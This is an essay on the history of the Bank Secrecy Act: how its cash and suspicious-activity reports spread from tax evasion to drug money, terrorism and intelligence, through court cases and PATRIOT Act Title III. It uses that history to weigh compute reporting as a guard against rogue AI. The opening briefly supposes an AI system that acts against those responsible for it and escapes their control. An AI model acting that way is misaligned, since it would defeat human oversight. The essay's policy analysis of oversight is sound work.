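# Purpose expansion of financial surveillance: from drug money to terrorism and sanctions, and what it implies for compute reporting

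## What was the Bank Secrecy Act built to report, and how did it become a tool against drug money?

The Bank Secrecy Act is a United States law of 1970 that makes banks and other financial firms keep records on their customers and report some of their transactions to the Treasury. Since then officials have used the reports against tax evaders, drug traffickers, terrorists and countries under sanctions, and more recently in immigration enforcement and investigations of political groups. This history is relevant to compute reporting, which some people who study the dangers of AI want governments to require. Compute reporting would oblige AI developers, chip sellers or cloud firms to tell a government who is using large amounts of compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models) and for what. Its supporters worry about rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against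 the intentions of those responsible for it and escapes their control. Training a very capable system takes a great deal of hardware, which is easier to find and count than software. A government with such reports would know who could be building a dangerous system, and might notice one running where nobody had authorised it. But officials might also use the reports for export control, industrial policy and ordinary law enforcement, as they used bank reports for one new purpose after another.

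Purpose expansion, which scholars also call function creep, is the use of data or powers created for one stated aim to pursue another. Applying this definition to the Bank Secrecy Act is not straightforward, because it depends on the stated aim, and the aim Congress wrote into the statute was much wider than the problems its members had been hearing about.

### Swiss accounts and the tax man

Those problems largely concerned Switzerland. Congressman Wright Patman introduced the bill in December 1969, and Senator William Proxmire introduced a Senate version in April 1970. Witnesses from the Justice Department, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Defense Department told the House banking committee what Americans were doing with secret foreign accounts. The committee's list, which the U.S. Supreme Court reprinted when it reviewed the Act in 1974,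 included evading income tax, buying gold, dodging the securities laws, financing corporate takeovers, stealing from defence and foreign-aid funds and depositing black-market profits from Vietnam. The reprinted passage mentions organised crime more than once and narcotics once, after illegal gambling and skimming. The committee was most indignant about tax. It thought it grossly unfair that the rich could hide income in Zurich while everyone else was asking for tax relief, and it cited a former federal prosecutor in New York who considered the secret foreign account the largest tax loophole in American law. Proxmire told the Senate that the bill was meant to reduce white-collar crime.

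The committee also had a domestic complaint. Some of the larger banks had stopped photocopying the cheques they handled, so investigators were losing evidence they had long relied on.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-508* (1970) dealt with both complaints. Its first title required banks to record their customers' identities and, where the Treasury ordered it, keep copies of cheques. Its second title required anyone carrying more than $5,000 in cash or similar instruments across the border to declare it, people with foreign accounts to disclose them, and domestic banks to report cash transactions. Congress left the amount, form and timing of the domestic reports to the Treasury, which set the threshold at $10,000 in regulations it issued in 1972. These reports became known as currency transaction reports, which banks file automatically on cash transactions above $10,000 in a day.

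The U.S. Supreme Court noted that banks had already been reporting large cash transactions for nearly thirty years under older Treasury regulations, which rested in part on the Trading with the Enemy Act and the First War Powers Act of 1941. Those regulations already used the $10,000 threshold, along with a $1,000 threshold for transactions in large bills. They left banks to judge whether a transaction was out of keeping with the customer's business. When the Treasury simplified the reporting form in 1959, about a decade before Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, it remarked on how valuable the reports had been to law enforcement.

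Congress's stated purpose for the Bank Secrecy Act was to have the Treasury require reports that have "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". The purpose clause doesn't mention Switzerland, tax havens or organised crime. A companion section required the Treasury to share the contents of reports with any other federal department whose head asked, provided that the department's purpose was consistent with the Act. The purpose clause is so broad that it is hard to think of an investigation that would fail this test.

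Using the reports against drug money was plainly a new purpose, given the problems Congress was trying to fix. Drug money was a passing item in a campaign about tax and white-collar crime, but over the next twenty-five years the system was rebuilt around it. One could argue that the text already covered this use, since trafficking is a crime and the reports were for criminal investigations. The clause was so broad that nobody had to amend it first.

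### The courts step back

The first regulations appeared in April 1972. By June, a California bank, several depositors, the California Bankers Association and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued, relying mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. A three-judge district court agreed with them about the domestic cash reports. The Act allowed the Treasury to demand a report on almost any payment, including personal cheques. The judges held that this power was too broad to be constitutional, even though the Treasury had so far used little of it.

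In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, held that the lower court should have considered only the reports the Treasury did require, not those it might require some day. He considered the existing demand modest because it covered unusually large cash transactions to which the bank was itself a party, and a bank has no unqualified right to keep its affairs secret. None of the depositors had alleged a cash transaction above $10,000, so they lacked standing, and the Court did not decide whether a customer could object to the report. The ACLU feared that investigators would use bank records to identify its members and donors. The majority called that claim premature because the government had not yet asked for any such records.

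Rehnquist's approach is ordinary judicial caution, but it suits a programme that grows in small steps, because opponents cannot challenge everything the law permits at once. They have to wait for each expansion and challenge it separately.

Justice Lewis Powell, in a concurrence joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, accepted the $10,000 rule but warned that a significant extension would raise hard constitutional questions. He wrote that a person's payments reveal a good deal about their "activities, associations, and beliefs", and he added that the Act let officials read the reports without asking a judge. Three other justices dissented, so five of the nine had either voted against the government or warned against extending the rule much further.

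Two years later Powell wrote the opinion that largely undercut his own warning. In January 1973 firemen at a burning warehouse in Kathleen, Georgia, found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents took grand jury subpoenas to two banks where the tenant, Mitch Miller, had accounts. The banks showed the agents their microfilm without telling Miller. At trial prosecutors used copies of his cheques to prove that the conspirators had rented a van and bought radio equipment, sheet metal and pipe. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective and that the government had got round the Fourth Amendment by making the banks copy his papers and then collecting the copies.

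In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment claim over the records their bank holds. The Court reasoned that the records belonged to the banks and that Miller had voluntarily given them the information in the course of business. Anyone who does that takes the risk that the other party will pass the information to the government. Justice Powell wrote that this holds even if the customer revealed it "on the assumption that it will be used only for a limited purpose".

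For purpose expansion, the most important part of *Miller* is the half-sentence about limited purposes. It means that the Fourth Amendment does not limit the use of bank data to the purpose for which the customer gave it, so Congress or the Treasury would have to write any such limit. *Miller* concerned records that agents obtained with targeted subpoenas, however, and Powell explicitly distinguished these from a wide-ranging inquiry at the discretion of officials. Reports sent to the government automatically look more like that inquiry than like a subpoena, but the reasoning about information given to a third party applies equally to them.

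EPIC's *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, a summary by a privacy organisation, describes the 1978 law of that name as essentially a reaction to *Miller*. The law generally requires federal agencies to give customers notice and a chance to object before a bank discloses their records. But it exempts reports that another federal statute already requires, so banks kept filing currency transaction reports without notice to customers.

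### The cocaine years

The Act's reporting rules were of little use to investigators for most of the 1970s. The President's Commission on Organized Crime found in *The Cash Connection* (October 1984) that the government had not enforced the Act vigorously in its first decade. The Treasury took several years to set up a system for collecting and analysing reports. Penalties were trivial. The currency dealer Deak-Perera, convicted in 1978 of failing to report deposits in an $11 million laundering scheme, was fined $20,000, and a subsidiary received another $40,000 in civil penalties. The IRS assigned the equivalent of eight full-time staff to check more than 2,000 currency exchanges, precious-metal dealers and similar firms. In the year before the Commission reported, those examiners had not referred any potential violations for criminal investigation.

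However, the number of currency transaction reports that banks filed rose from 121,000 in 1979 to 535,000 in 1983. The 1983 reports covered $20.6 billion in transactions.

Cocaine and heroin prompted the new interest. President Reagan had set up the Commission in 1983 under a federal appeals judge, Irving Kaufman, to study organised crime in general. Its members knew that respectable companies laundered money too, and described how Gulf Oil and Lockheed had hidden bribes to foreign officials. But they judged that drug traffickers created by far the greatest demand for laundering, and they devoted this first report mainly to drug cash. In one example, officers of the Great American Bank in Florida took a fee for processing boxes of banknotes without filing reports, and handled more than $94 million for three narcotics organisations in about sixteen months. In another, customs agents stopped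 a Learjet bound for Panama with over $5 million in unreported cash on board.

One practical reason the Act was so readily used against drug money is that it required reports on cash. Street sales of drugs produce large numbers of small banknotes, which the seller has to get into a bank or out of the country, and a cash report can record that step. It works much less well against a tax evader with a Swiss account, who can move money by wire or bank draft. The Commission listed both among the things that banks did not have to report. The currency transaction report therefore suited the drug trade better than the problem that had worried Patman's committee.

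The Commission also asked the Treasury to analyse, for the first time, all its data on cash moving between the United States and Hong Kong, partly to learn whether the reports could inform foreign policy. Nobody had stressed that use in 1970. One American institution in Hong Kong had handled about $700 million in US banknotes in 1982 and more than $1 billion in 1983. About half of this went back to the United States, and many of the notes were small. The Commission took this as a sign of heroin money, though it conceded that the Treasury had no direct evidence. The purpose had shifted from helping with investigations and proceedings, as Congress had wanted, to adding up cash flows to work out which foreign governments Washington should press.

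The Commission saw two gaps in the Act. First, a launderer who filed every report correctly had committed no offence under it, so prosecutors had to prove some other crime. Second, a launderer could often avoid the reports. Luis Pinto, a member of a cocaine ring who banked in Covington, Kentucky, would withdraw $10,000 from each of several branches on the same day, because banks had to report only larger amounts. The Commission asked Congress to make laundering a crime, raise the penalties, allow wiretaps in laundering cases, protect banks from lawsuits when they volunteered information, and make it easier for the Treasury to share reports with other agencies.

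Much of this became law within a few years, when Congress passed the Money Laundering Control Act as part of the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986. Legislative Intent Service's *Title 31, United States Code Section 5318* (2021), a history of one of the reporting provisions, traces that provision's 1986 amendments to the same act (Public Law 99-570). According to Foreign Policy In Focus, the change made laundering a crime in its own right, along with "structuring", the splitting of transactions to avoid a currency transaction report. A person with $27,000 who makes three deposits of $9,000 to keep the bank from filing a report now commits a federal offence even if the money was honestly earned, so prosecutors no longer have to show where the cash came from.

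*Anti-Money Laundering*, a white paper by the law professor Judge and the economist Kashyap, traces the additions from there. The 1986 law also gave the government new forfeiture powers and required banks to set up internal compliance controls. In 1988 Congress declared a drug-free America national policy and, in the same act, widened the reporting rules again. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against laundering, began in 1989 in response to what the leading industrial countries called the "devastating" drug problem. In 1990 the Treasury created the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, the bureau that now collects the reports and gives other agencies access to them. A 1994 law required money transmitters, cheque cashers and similar businesses to register with FinCEN, because closer scrutiny of banks was pushing drug cash towards them.

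The most far-reaching addition came from the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992, which let the Treasury itself require reports of suspicious transactions. Bank regulators already required banks to report suspected crimes, including laundering, on criminal referral forms. Banks could also flag a suspicious deal on the currency transaction report, but only if it involved cash, according to GAO's *The U.S. Government Is Responding to the Problem*, a study by Congress's audit office from just before the change. In 1996, the suspicious activity report replaced the referral forms. A financial firm files this confidential report when it suspects that a transaction involves crime. According to the ACLU's *Financial Privacy, Reporting Requirements Under the Bank Secrecy Act*, the duty to report begins at $5,000, whether or not the transaction involves cash.

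A bank files a currency transaction report whenever a cash transaction exceeds a set amount. A suspicious activity report, by contrast, records the judgement of someone at the bank who has studied a customer's behaviour, decided that it looks wrong and written down why. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) quotes the regulations, which require firms to report "any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". According to the same paper, drug trafficking was the main reason Congress kept strengthening the Act in these years, but the reporting duty covers every other offence too. The structuring offence also applies regardless of where the money came from.

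It is hard to say how much this affected the drug trade. GAO credited the reports with helping investigators uncover narcotics laundering, but also some tax violations and embezzlement, so the system still served its original purpose. The most pointed criticism in Judge and Kashyap is from the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar, who found that a primary effect of the laundering laws in the 1990s was to lengthen sentences, because prosecutors added laundering charges to low-level drug cases. Few of the people who voted for these laws intended to punish small dealers more harshly. Judge and Kashyap describe the history as largely a one-way ratchet, in which the system's aims and scope grew with only occasional attempts to rebalance it. The scope grew even without new decisions, because the Treasury has never raised the $10,000 threshold and inflation has brought many more transactions within the rule.

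By the end of the 1990s, the government had a bureau, a database, a reporting duty that covered any crime, and a body of case law under which the Fourth Amendment did not block the reporting. Congress could build on all of this when it added terrorism to the purpose clause in 2001 (U.S. Code, *§ 5311. Declaration of purpose*).

### From the teller to the investigator

Suppose a customer brings $14,000 in cash to a bank branch. Because the sum is above $10,000, the bank must report it to the Treasury. The first regulations exempted established customers whose cash dealings were normal for their business, such as a busy supermarket, but the bank had to give the Treasury their names on demand. For anyone else, the teller asks for identification and someone at the bank completes the form. The 1970s version, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in a footnote to *Shultz*, had spaces for the customer's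 name, address, occupation and social security number, similar details for anyone they were acting for, the amount and denominations of the cash, the kind of identification shown and the name of the bank. The bank had to file the report even if the teller suspected nothing, and nobody had to tell the customer about it.

At the time, the form went to the IRS. If an agent in another department wanted to see it, the Treasury's regulation required the head of that department to ask in writing, state the particular information wanted, identify the criminal, tax or regulatory investigation it was for, and explain the official need. The department then had to keep the information confidential and could disclose it only for official purposes connected with that investigation. This was a modest use limit, which is a legal rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for others. It tied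 each disclosure to a case but did not restrict the kind of crime. The President's Commission on Organized Crime listed the restrictions on sharing among the reasons suspicions took so long to confirm, and wanted them loosened.

Banks now file reports electronically with FinCEN, which keeps them all in one database. Investigators and analysts at agencies that have an access agreement with FinCEN can search the database themselves, without a warrant or subpoena. They enter a name, address or account number and get back the reports in which it appears, including reports from banks they didn't know the person used.

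A suspicious activity report takes a little longer to arrive. A teller or monitoring software flags the activity, and a compliance officer reviews the account. If the activity still seems suspicious, the officer writes a narrative of what happened and why it seems wrong. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. Once filed, the report goes into the same database and comes up in the same searches.

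A search result is usually only a lead. To get the statements and cheques behind it, the investigator normally subpoenas the bank. The agents in Miller's case learned nothing from his banks until they reached this step.

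## What did Title III of the USA PATRIOT Act change, and what did it take over unchanged?

The U.S. Congress passed the *USA PATRIOT Act* (2001) in response to the September 11 attacks, and it became law forty-five days after them, on October 26. Title III gave intelligence agencies access to bank reports, required more businesses to file such reports, and gave the Treasury new powers over foreign banks. It hardly changed the reports themselves, and banks kept filing the currency transaction reports and suspicious activity reports they had filed during the drug war, at the same thresholds.

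### Who may read the reports

Section 358 added intelligence work to the Bank Secrecy Act's purpose clause. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 replaced the clause with a longer one.

| Version of the purpose clause | What the reports are for |
|---|---|
| Before section 358 | Criminal, tax or regulatory investigations or proceedings |
| After section 358 (2001) | The same, plus "intelligence or counterintelligence activities, including analysis, to protect against international terrorism" |
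| After the 2020 Act | Investigations, proceedings and risk assessments; intelligence work against any terrorism; preventing laundering and terrorist financing; tracking money with a criminal source or a criminal aim; assessing risks to the financial system and national security; sharing information among firms, regulators and law enforcement |

An FBI agent investigating a bombing could already use the reports under the old wording, because a bombing is a crime. The words added in 2001 were for people who don't investigate crimes, such as intelligence analysts. An analyst may study a group for years without meaning to bring a case, and a clause about investigations and proceedings did not obviously cover that work. Congress had left the purpose clause unchanged in the 1980s, when drug traffickers became a new target of the reports, but it amended the clause in 2001 to cover this new kind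 of user.

Because the Bank Secrecy Act already let the Treasury share reports for any purpose consistent with the Act, each purpose that Congress added also widened the sharing. Section 358 also named intelligence agencies among the bodies that could request reports and receive suspicious activity reports. The Treasury may, but need not, require those agencies to account for how they use the information.

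Section 358 also allowed the new uses for reports that banks had filed before the Act. For example, a form that a bank filed in 1994 because a customer deposited $12,000 in cash became available for intelligence analysis in 2001. Neither the customer nor the bank could have known of that use when the form was filed. After *Miller*, the customer could hardly have objected under the Fourth Amendment.

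Section 358 also added terrorism investigations and analysis to the exceptions in the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which generally requires notice to customers. Another part of the section requires credit bureaus to give everything in a consumer's file to an agency working on international terrorism. The agency needs only a written certification from one of its own senior officials that the information is necessary. The bureau is not allowed to tell the consumer.

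Section 361 established FinCEN by statute, where it had operated since 1990 under a departmental order, and added support for intelligence work against international terrorism to its duties. Congress also required the Treasury to set standards for who could see the data, how it could be used, and how FinCEN would screen out information closely associated with the exercise of constitutional rights. This provision directly addresses Justice Powell's 1974 concern that payments reveal a person's associations and beliefs. But Congress left the Treasury, which runs the database, to write the standards, and required it to follow the Privacy Act and the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which section 358 had just weakened.

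Congress passed the 2020 Act on January 1, 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026). The new purpose clause, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Records and Reports on Monetary Instruments Transactions* (2020), omits the word "international" before "terrorism", so intelligence agencies may now use the reports against domestic terrorism too. In a companion provision on bank records, the 2001 text included a finding that the records could help protect against both domestic and international terrorism, but its statement of purpose mentioned only the international kind. The 2020 clause also covers assessing financial-crime risks to safeguard national security. This is a looser test than usefulness in an investigation, because an official can assess a risk without suspecting anybody.

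### Power over foreign banks

A foreign bank that wants to make payments in dollars usually keeps an account at an American bank, known as a correspondent account. Without one, it is largely shut out of dollar business. Four sections of Title III use these accounts to put pressure on foreign banks that American law could not easily reach.

Section 311 was new. It lets the Treasury declare a foreign country, a foreign bank, a class of transactions or a type of account to be a "primary money laundering concern". The Secretary of the Treasury must first consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General and find reasonable grounds. The Treasury can then choose among five special measures. Four of them make American banks collect or report information:

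- records or reports on transactions with the target;
- the real owners of accounts that foreigners hold in the United States;
- the identity of a foreign bank's customers who can use its American account directly;
- the same information about customers whose payments pass through a correspondent account.

The fifth measure forbids American banks to keep correspondent accounts for the target, or sets conditions on those accounts. The Treasury can impose any of the first four measures by an order that lapses after 120 days unless a regulation replaces it. It can impose the fifth only by regulation, after also consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve. The Treasury may weigh evidence that terrorists have done business in a country, along with factors such as organised crime, bank secrecy and official corruption, but a country can qualify without any link to terrorism. The Treasury must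 also consider the effect on American foreign policy, so section 311 was never purely a law enforcement tool, and the Treasury later used it alongside sanctions.

Section 312 requires financial firms to investigate foreign customers with correspondent or private banking accounts. The law defines a private banking account as one with a minimum deposit of $1 million and a personal manager. For these accounts, the firm must find out who owns the money and where it came from, and it must investigate more closely if the customer is a senior foreign politician or a politician's relative or close associate. These duties took effect 270 days after enactment and covered both existing and new accounts. They revived a know-your-customer proposal that bank regulators had abandoned in 1999.

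Section 313 introduced a ban on American banks and brokers keeping correspondent accounts for shell banks (those with no physical presence in any country), unless the shell bank belongs to a properly supervised bank. American banks and brokers must also take reasonable steps to stop other foreign banks from using such accounts to serve shell banks. The ban took effect on December 25, 2001.

Section 319 extended forfeiture law and created a new power to obtain foreign banks' records. Suppose a trafficker deposits $2 million in a Caribbean bank that has an account in New York. Prosecutors with a forfeiture case against the money can treat it as if it had been deposited in New York, and seize up to $2 million from the Caribbean bank's account there without tracing the money. The section expressly covers forfeitures under the Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug law. It also lets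 the Treasury or the Attorney General subpoena a foreign bank's records related to its American account, including records held abroad. If the foreign bank neither complies nor contests the subpoena in court, officials can order its American bank to close the account within ten business days, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for each day's delay. A separate rule gives American banks 120 hours to answer a regulator's request for information about a customer or about their own compliance.

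### Duties at home, and a rule that had failed in 1999

Section 352 requires every financial institution to run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. According to *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financial Enforcement Regimes* (Zagaris, 2004), an article by a Washington lawyer, the 1992 law that created suspicious activity reports had already let the Treasury demand programmes with the same four parts. Congress now made them mandatory, though the Treasury could still exempt some kinds of firm.

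Section 356 also extended an existing requirement, the filing of suspicious activity reports, to securities brokers and dealers. It ordered the Treasury to propose rules before January 1, 2002 and issue the final rules by July, and allowed it to add futures and commodity firms later. Another section extended reporting to informal money transfer networks, which move funds outside the banking system. Neither section changed the definition of suspicious activity.

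Section 326 resembles rules that the Federal Reserve and three other federal regulators proposed in December 1998, which would have required banks to set up full "know your customer" programmes. Banks objected to designing and constantly updating such systems, particularly for private banking and offshore accounts. Zagaris reports enormous opposition from groups on both the far left and the far right. The regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999.

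Two and a half years later, section 326 ordered the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. A bank must verify the person's identity as far as is reasonable and practicable, keep a record of the information it used, and check the name against government lists of known or suspected terrorists. Together with the investigations that section 312 requires, these duties resemble the abandoned rule in many respects, although Zagaris considers them somewhat less strict. Bankers often call them know-your-customer rules.

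The list check was the part of section 326 most closely tied to terrorism. The requirements to verify identity and keep the evidence would have worked just as well against drug money or tax evasion, and regulators had earlier failed to get a version of them adopted when they justified them on those grounds.

### What was in the drawer

Title III passed quickly partly because much of the thinking behind it was old. The Congressional Research Service's December 2001 guide, *International Money Laundering Abatement and Anti-Terrorist Financing Act of 2001*, notes that each of the previous several Congresses had examined whether the money laundering laws were adequate. None had found enough support to legislate. The September 11 attacks created that support by drawing attention to how terrorists raised money and how banks might help cut it off.

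Congress listed thirteen purposes for Title III, and only two of them mention terrorism. One pairs it with international money laundering, and the other concerns the right to challenge terrorism-related forfeitures. Most of the rest are about offshore banking, special scrutiny of foreign banks, gaps in the 1986 laundering law and better reporting. The last is about corrupt foreign officials who use American banks for personal gain and about returning stolen assets to their countries. Section 315 added bribery of officials, embezzlement of public funds and certain smuggling and export control violations to the foreign crimes whose proceeds it is illegal to launder in the United States. Some of these offences may occasionally help a terrorist, but a law meant only to fight terrorism would be unlikely to start with them.

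Title III grew out of a Senate bill, S. 1510, and a House bill, H.R. 3004. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Financial Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001* (2001) contains the text of the House bill and is dated October 17, nine days before the final Act became law. The bill already had sections on special measures against foreign countries and banks, due diligence for correspondent and private banking accounts, shell banks, anti-laundering programmes, identity verification and intelligence agencies' access to reports. It also had two sections on internet gambling that Title III left out. The bill opened with six findings to justify a new offence of smuggling bulk cash. According to these findings, the reporting rules had driven drug dealers and other criminals out of the banks, so they now had to carry banknotes across the border. Terrorism appeared once in the findings, in a list of crimes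 that included drug trafficking and tax evasion.

This bill came after the attacks, so it can't prove that any particular section existed before them, but it does show that its drafters were still largely describing the drug trade under a title that included "anti-terrorism." Purpose expansion here involved more than applying an old system to a new purpose, because people who had wanted to strengthen that system for other reasons used the new purpose to get their measures passed. There was nothing improper in this, and some of them may have believed that the same measures would work against terrorists. The emergency therefore explains little about why each power took the form it did.

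### How a 314(a) request works

Searching FinCEN's database turns up people whom a financial firm has already reported. Section 314(a) led to a new way to find accounts that nobody has reported, and officials have found it useful well beyond terrorism.

The statute told the Treasury to write regulations encouraging law enforcement agencies to share information with financial firms about people suspected, on credible evidence, of terrorist acts or money laundering. It suggested that the procedures could focus on the finances of terrorist groups, their dealings with drug traffickers and the identification of their accounts. It also allowed the Treasury to make each firm name someone to receive the information and monitor the accounts. The regulation that FinCEN completed in 2002 goes further and requires firms that receive a name to search their records for it and report any match.

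FinCEN (2025) describes how the system now works. A state detective might suspect that the owner of several car washes is laundering money without knowing where the owner banks.

1. The detective's agency reviews the case and sends the request to FinCEN. It must certify that the investigation rests on credible evidence of terrorist financing or money laundering. Federal, state and local agencies can make requests, as can law enforcement agencies from the European Union. FinCEN can also run searches for itself or for other parts of the Treasury.

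2. FinCEN reviews the request. If it approves, it adds the owner's name, address and other identifying details to a secure website, and alerts its contacts at financial firms across the country. It sends these alerts every two weeks.

3. Each firm searches its records for accounts that the owner has held in the past twelve months. It also looks for transactions in the past six months that were not linked to an account, such as a money transfer the owner bought with cash.

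4. A firm with a match has two weeks to report it through the website. A firm without one doesn't reply.

5. The detective learns which firms have an account or a transaction in the owner's name. To get the statements, the detective has to use a subpoena or some other legal process and meet the usual standard for it.

As FinCEN stresses, a 314(a) request provides lead information and does not replace a subpoena, but the lead is very useful. Previously, an investigator had to know or guess where a suspect banked before a subpoena could help. A 314(a) request makes thousands of firms search at once, without a warrant or subpoena, even if the suspect has never done anything a bank would report. The main safeguard is the certification, which comes from the agency that wants the search.

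Under section 314(a), a financial firm may use the information it receives only to identify and report activities that may involve terrorism or money laundering. A bank shouldn't, for instance, use that information to decide whom to refuse a mortgage. The section contains no matching limit on what investigators may do with the firms' answers.

Because the statute covers money laundering as well as terrorism, ordinary criminal investigators could use the system from the start, and roughly nine in ten requests have concerned laundering. A power that Congress created in response to a terrorist attack thus became mainly a tool for the kind of case the Bank Secrecy Act already served, so purpose expansion can also go from terrorism to ordinary crime.

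Section 314(b), also new, allows two or more firms to share information about people, organisations or countries they suspect of terrorism or money laundering, once they have notified the Treasury. The section protects firms that follow its rules from lawsuits over these disclosures, including claims for breach of contract. Participation is voluntary. When banks do take part, one bank's suspicion can lead another to examine a customer it had never worried about, and perhaps to file its own suspicious activity report.

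### Clean money for a criminal end

Title III treated money laundering and terrorist financing as parts of one problem, but they work quite differently. The Congressional Research Service (2021) describes laundering as disguising assets so that people can use them without revealing their illicit source. Terrorist financing means raising money to sustain a terrorist group, and that money may come from legal sources.

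That is a problem for a reporting system that looks for signs that money came from crime. If a car wash deposits $40,000 in cash every week but never seems to have any customers, a bank officer can compare the deposits with the size of the business and describe the discrepancy. But a shop assistant might save $300 a month from wages and send it to a cousin abroad, who passes it to an armed group. The money is honestly earned, and the payments are far below the thresholds for either kind of report and look like any other family remittance. The officer would have to know what the cousin does with the money, which the account doesn't show.

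Lower thresholds would not solve this. They would bring in many more small payments, nearly all of them innocent, and the reports would still not show where the money ended up. Congress seems to have recognised at least part of the problem. It asked the Treasury to study whether to lower the suspicious activity threshold for informal money transfer networks, which was then $2,000. But it did not change the currency threshold, and in another section it asked for a study of how banks could file fewer currency reports of little use to investigators.

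Some terrorist groups do, however, raise money through crime, and section 314 specifically mentions their links with drug traffickers. Where a group sells drugs or smuggles cash, the old reports can still detect it. Zagaris saw the two systems as closely linked because their goals were similar, and both do try to deprive dangerous organisations of money. Some of the tools in Title III also don't depend on suspicious patterns. The list check in section 326 and the searches under section 314(a) begin with a name, so if the government already suspects the shop assistant, a 314(a) request will find the account, however small and regular the payments are.

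That help comes only after someone else has identified the suspect. The hope in 2001 was that banks would also notice terrorists nobody had yet identified. Congress relied on reports designed to spot the proceeds of crime to do this.

### The objection from the ACLU

The ACLU, which had fought the original Act in court, published *How the Anti-Terrorism Bill Puts Financial Privacy at Risk* (2001) three days before the USA PATRIOT Act became law. The ACLU accepted that the government needed to cut off terrorists' money, but argued that the bill went well beyond this goal and reached into the affairs of innocent customers.

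The ACLU's best point concerned the suspicious activity reports that section 358 would send to intelligence agencies. Most of these reports are about purely domestic transactions by people in the United States, and very few relate to foreign intelligence. The ACLU warned that the bill would put the CIA "back in the business of spying on Americans". It also objected that agencies could get credit reports secretly, without a judge's approval. It noted that section 351 would protect banks from contract claims when they reported customers, so a bank could promise privacy in its own policies and then disclose information with little fear of being sued.

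The sponsors' case, as recorded in the Act, was brief. In section 358, Congress found that, given the threat to the nation after September 11, bank records "may also have a high degree of usefulness" in intelligence work against terrorism. This explains why agencies might want the records, but doesn't address the complaint that most of the records concern things other than terrorism. Congress responded to that complaint by allowing intelligence agencies to use the reports only to protect against international terrorism, and by requiring the Treasury to write standards for access.

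The law did not let the CIA read bank reports for any reason it liked, so the ACLU's prediction was an exaggeration if that is what it meant. But the ACLU was right that Congress had limited only the agency's purpose, not which reports it could receive. An analyst with a proper purpose could receive a report about a suspected tax fraud in Ohio, and no court would check whether the purpose was genuine. A limit of this kind depends on officials applying it to themselves. It is also easy to loosen, as Congress did in the 2020 Act by leaving out one word.

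### Section 303 and the vote that never came

Section 303 allowed Congress to end all of Title III from October 1, 2004, the first day of the 2005 fiscal year. To do so, Congress had to enact a joint resolution, in words the section supplied, declaring that the title no longer had the force of law. These terms favoured keeping Title III, because it stayed in force if Congress did nothing. The section's heading referred to a four-year review, but the section did not require anyone to carry one out.

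A joint resolution of this kind has to pass both houses and go to the president, like an ordinary bill, so Congress could have repealed Title III in much the same way without section 303. The section added a faster procedure, especially in the Senate, for members who wanted a vote.

Several of the surveillance powers in Title II of the same Act were due to expire on December 31, 2005, a date Congress later moved to March 10, 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*. Supporters had to win a vote to keep those powers, which gave critics a deadline and some bargaining power. Critics of Title III instead had to assemble a majority to end it, and could expect a veto from any president who wanted to keep it.

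The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 repealed section 303, according to a note in the amended text of U.S. Congress' *USA PATRIOT Act* (2001). Congress thus removed the faster procedure for ending Title III in the same year that it became available.

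## Did reports designed for drug money find terrorists, and what are they used for now?

The September 11 hijackers kept their money in American banks, and no bank filed a suspicious activity report on any of them before the attacks. *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* (Roth, Greenburg and Wille, 2004), a study by staff of the commission that investigated the attacks, concluded that the banks had not missed anything. The controls of the time focused on drug trafficking and large-scale fraud, and could not have picked out the hijackers' transactions. The commissioners never formally approved the monograph, but the staff had seen the account statements, the FBI's spreadsheets and a good deal of classified intelligence.

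### How the hijackers banked

The 9/11 plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' accounts in the United States. *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, an appendix to the 9/11 Commission's monograph, traces each payment. About $130,000 arrived by wire, most of it from Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who worked for a computer wholesaler in Dubai and kept the hijackers' funds in a laundry bag at home. His largest transfer was $70,000, in September 2000. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who led the plot, was displeased when he heard, because he thought such a sum would alert the security services. Ali hadn't worried, because Dubai computer firms routinely sent similar amounts, and the transfer went through without trouble.

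The hijackers brought in most of the rest as cash and traveller's cheques, or drew on foreign accounts with bank cards. They opened their American accounts in their own names, with their own passports, and then made occasional large deposits and many small withdrawals, as foreign students often do. They came closest to attracting attention in June 2001, when a SunTrust branch in Florida refused to cash a $2,180 cheque for Marwan al Shehhi because his identity documents gave different addresses and the signature looked wrong. The bank told its other branches to watch the account for fraud but didn't report him to the government. The Commission's staff thought that even in hindsight the bank had no reason to.

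Zacarias Moussaoui, whom al Qaeda was also funding, brought more money into the country than anyone else connected with the attacks. He did declare $35,000 to customs in February 2001, as the Bank Secrecy Act requires of travellers carrying large sums, and he put $32,000 into an Oklahoma bank three days later. But arriving with a lot of money is legal, and officials could learn little more from the declaration than that he had done so.

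### The profile that nobody could write

After the attacks, the FBI looked for patterns in the hijackers' banking. The hijackers had come to banks in groups, called themselves students, spent heavily on flight schools and first-class air tickets, and received wires from the United Arab Emirates. Roth and colleagues point out that this profile might catch a second plot exactly like the first. The New York Clearinghouse, a consortium of the largest banks, spent two years trying to write a more general profile with government investigators and concluded that it couldn't be done.

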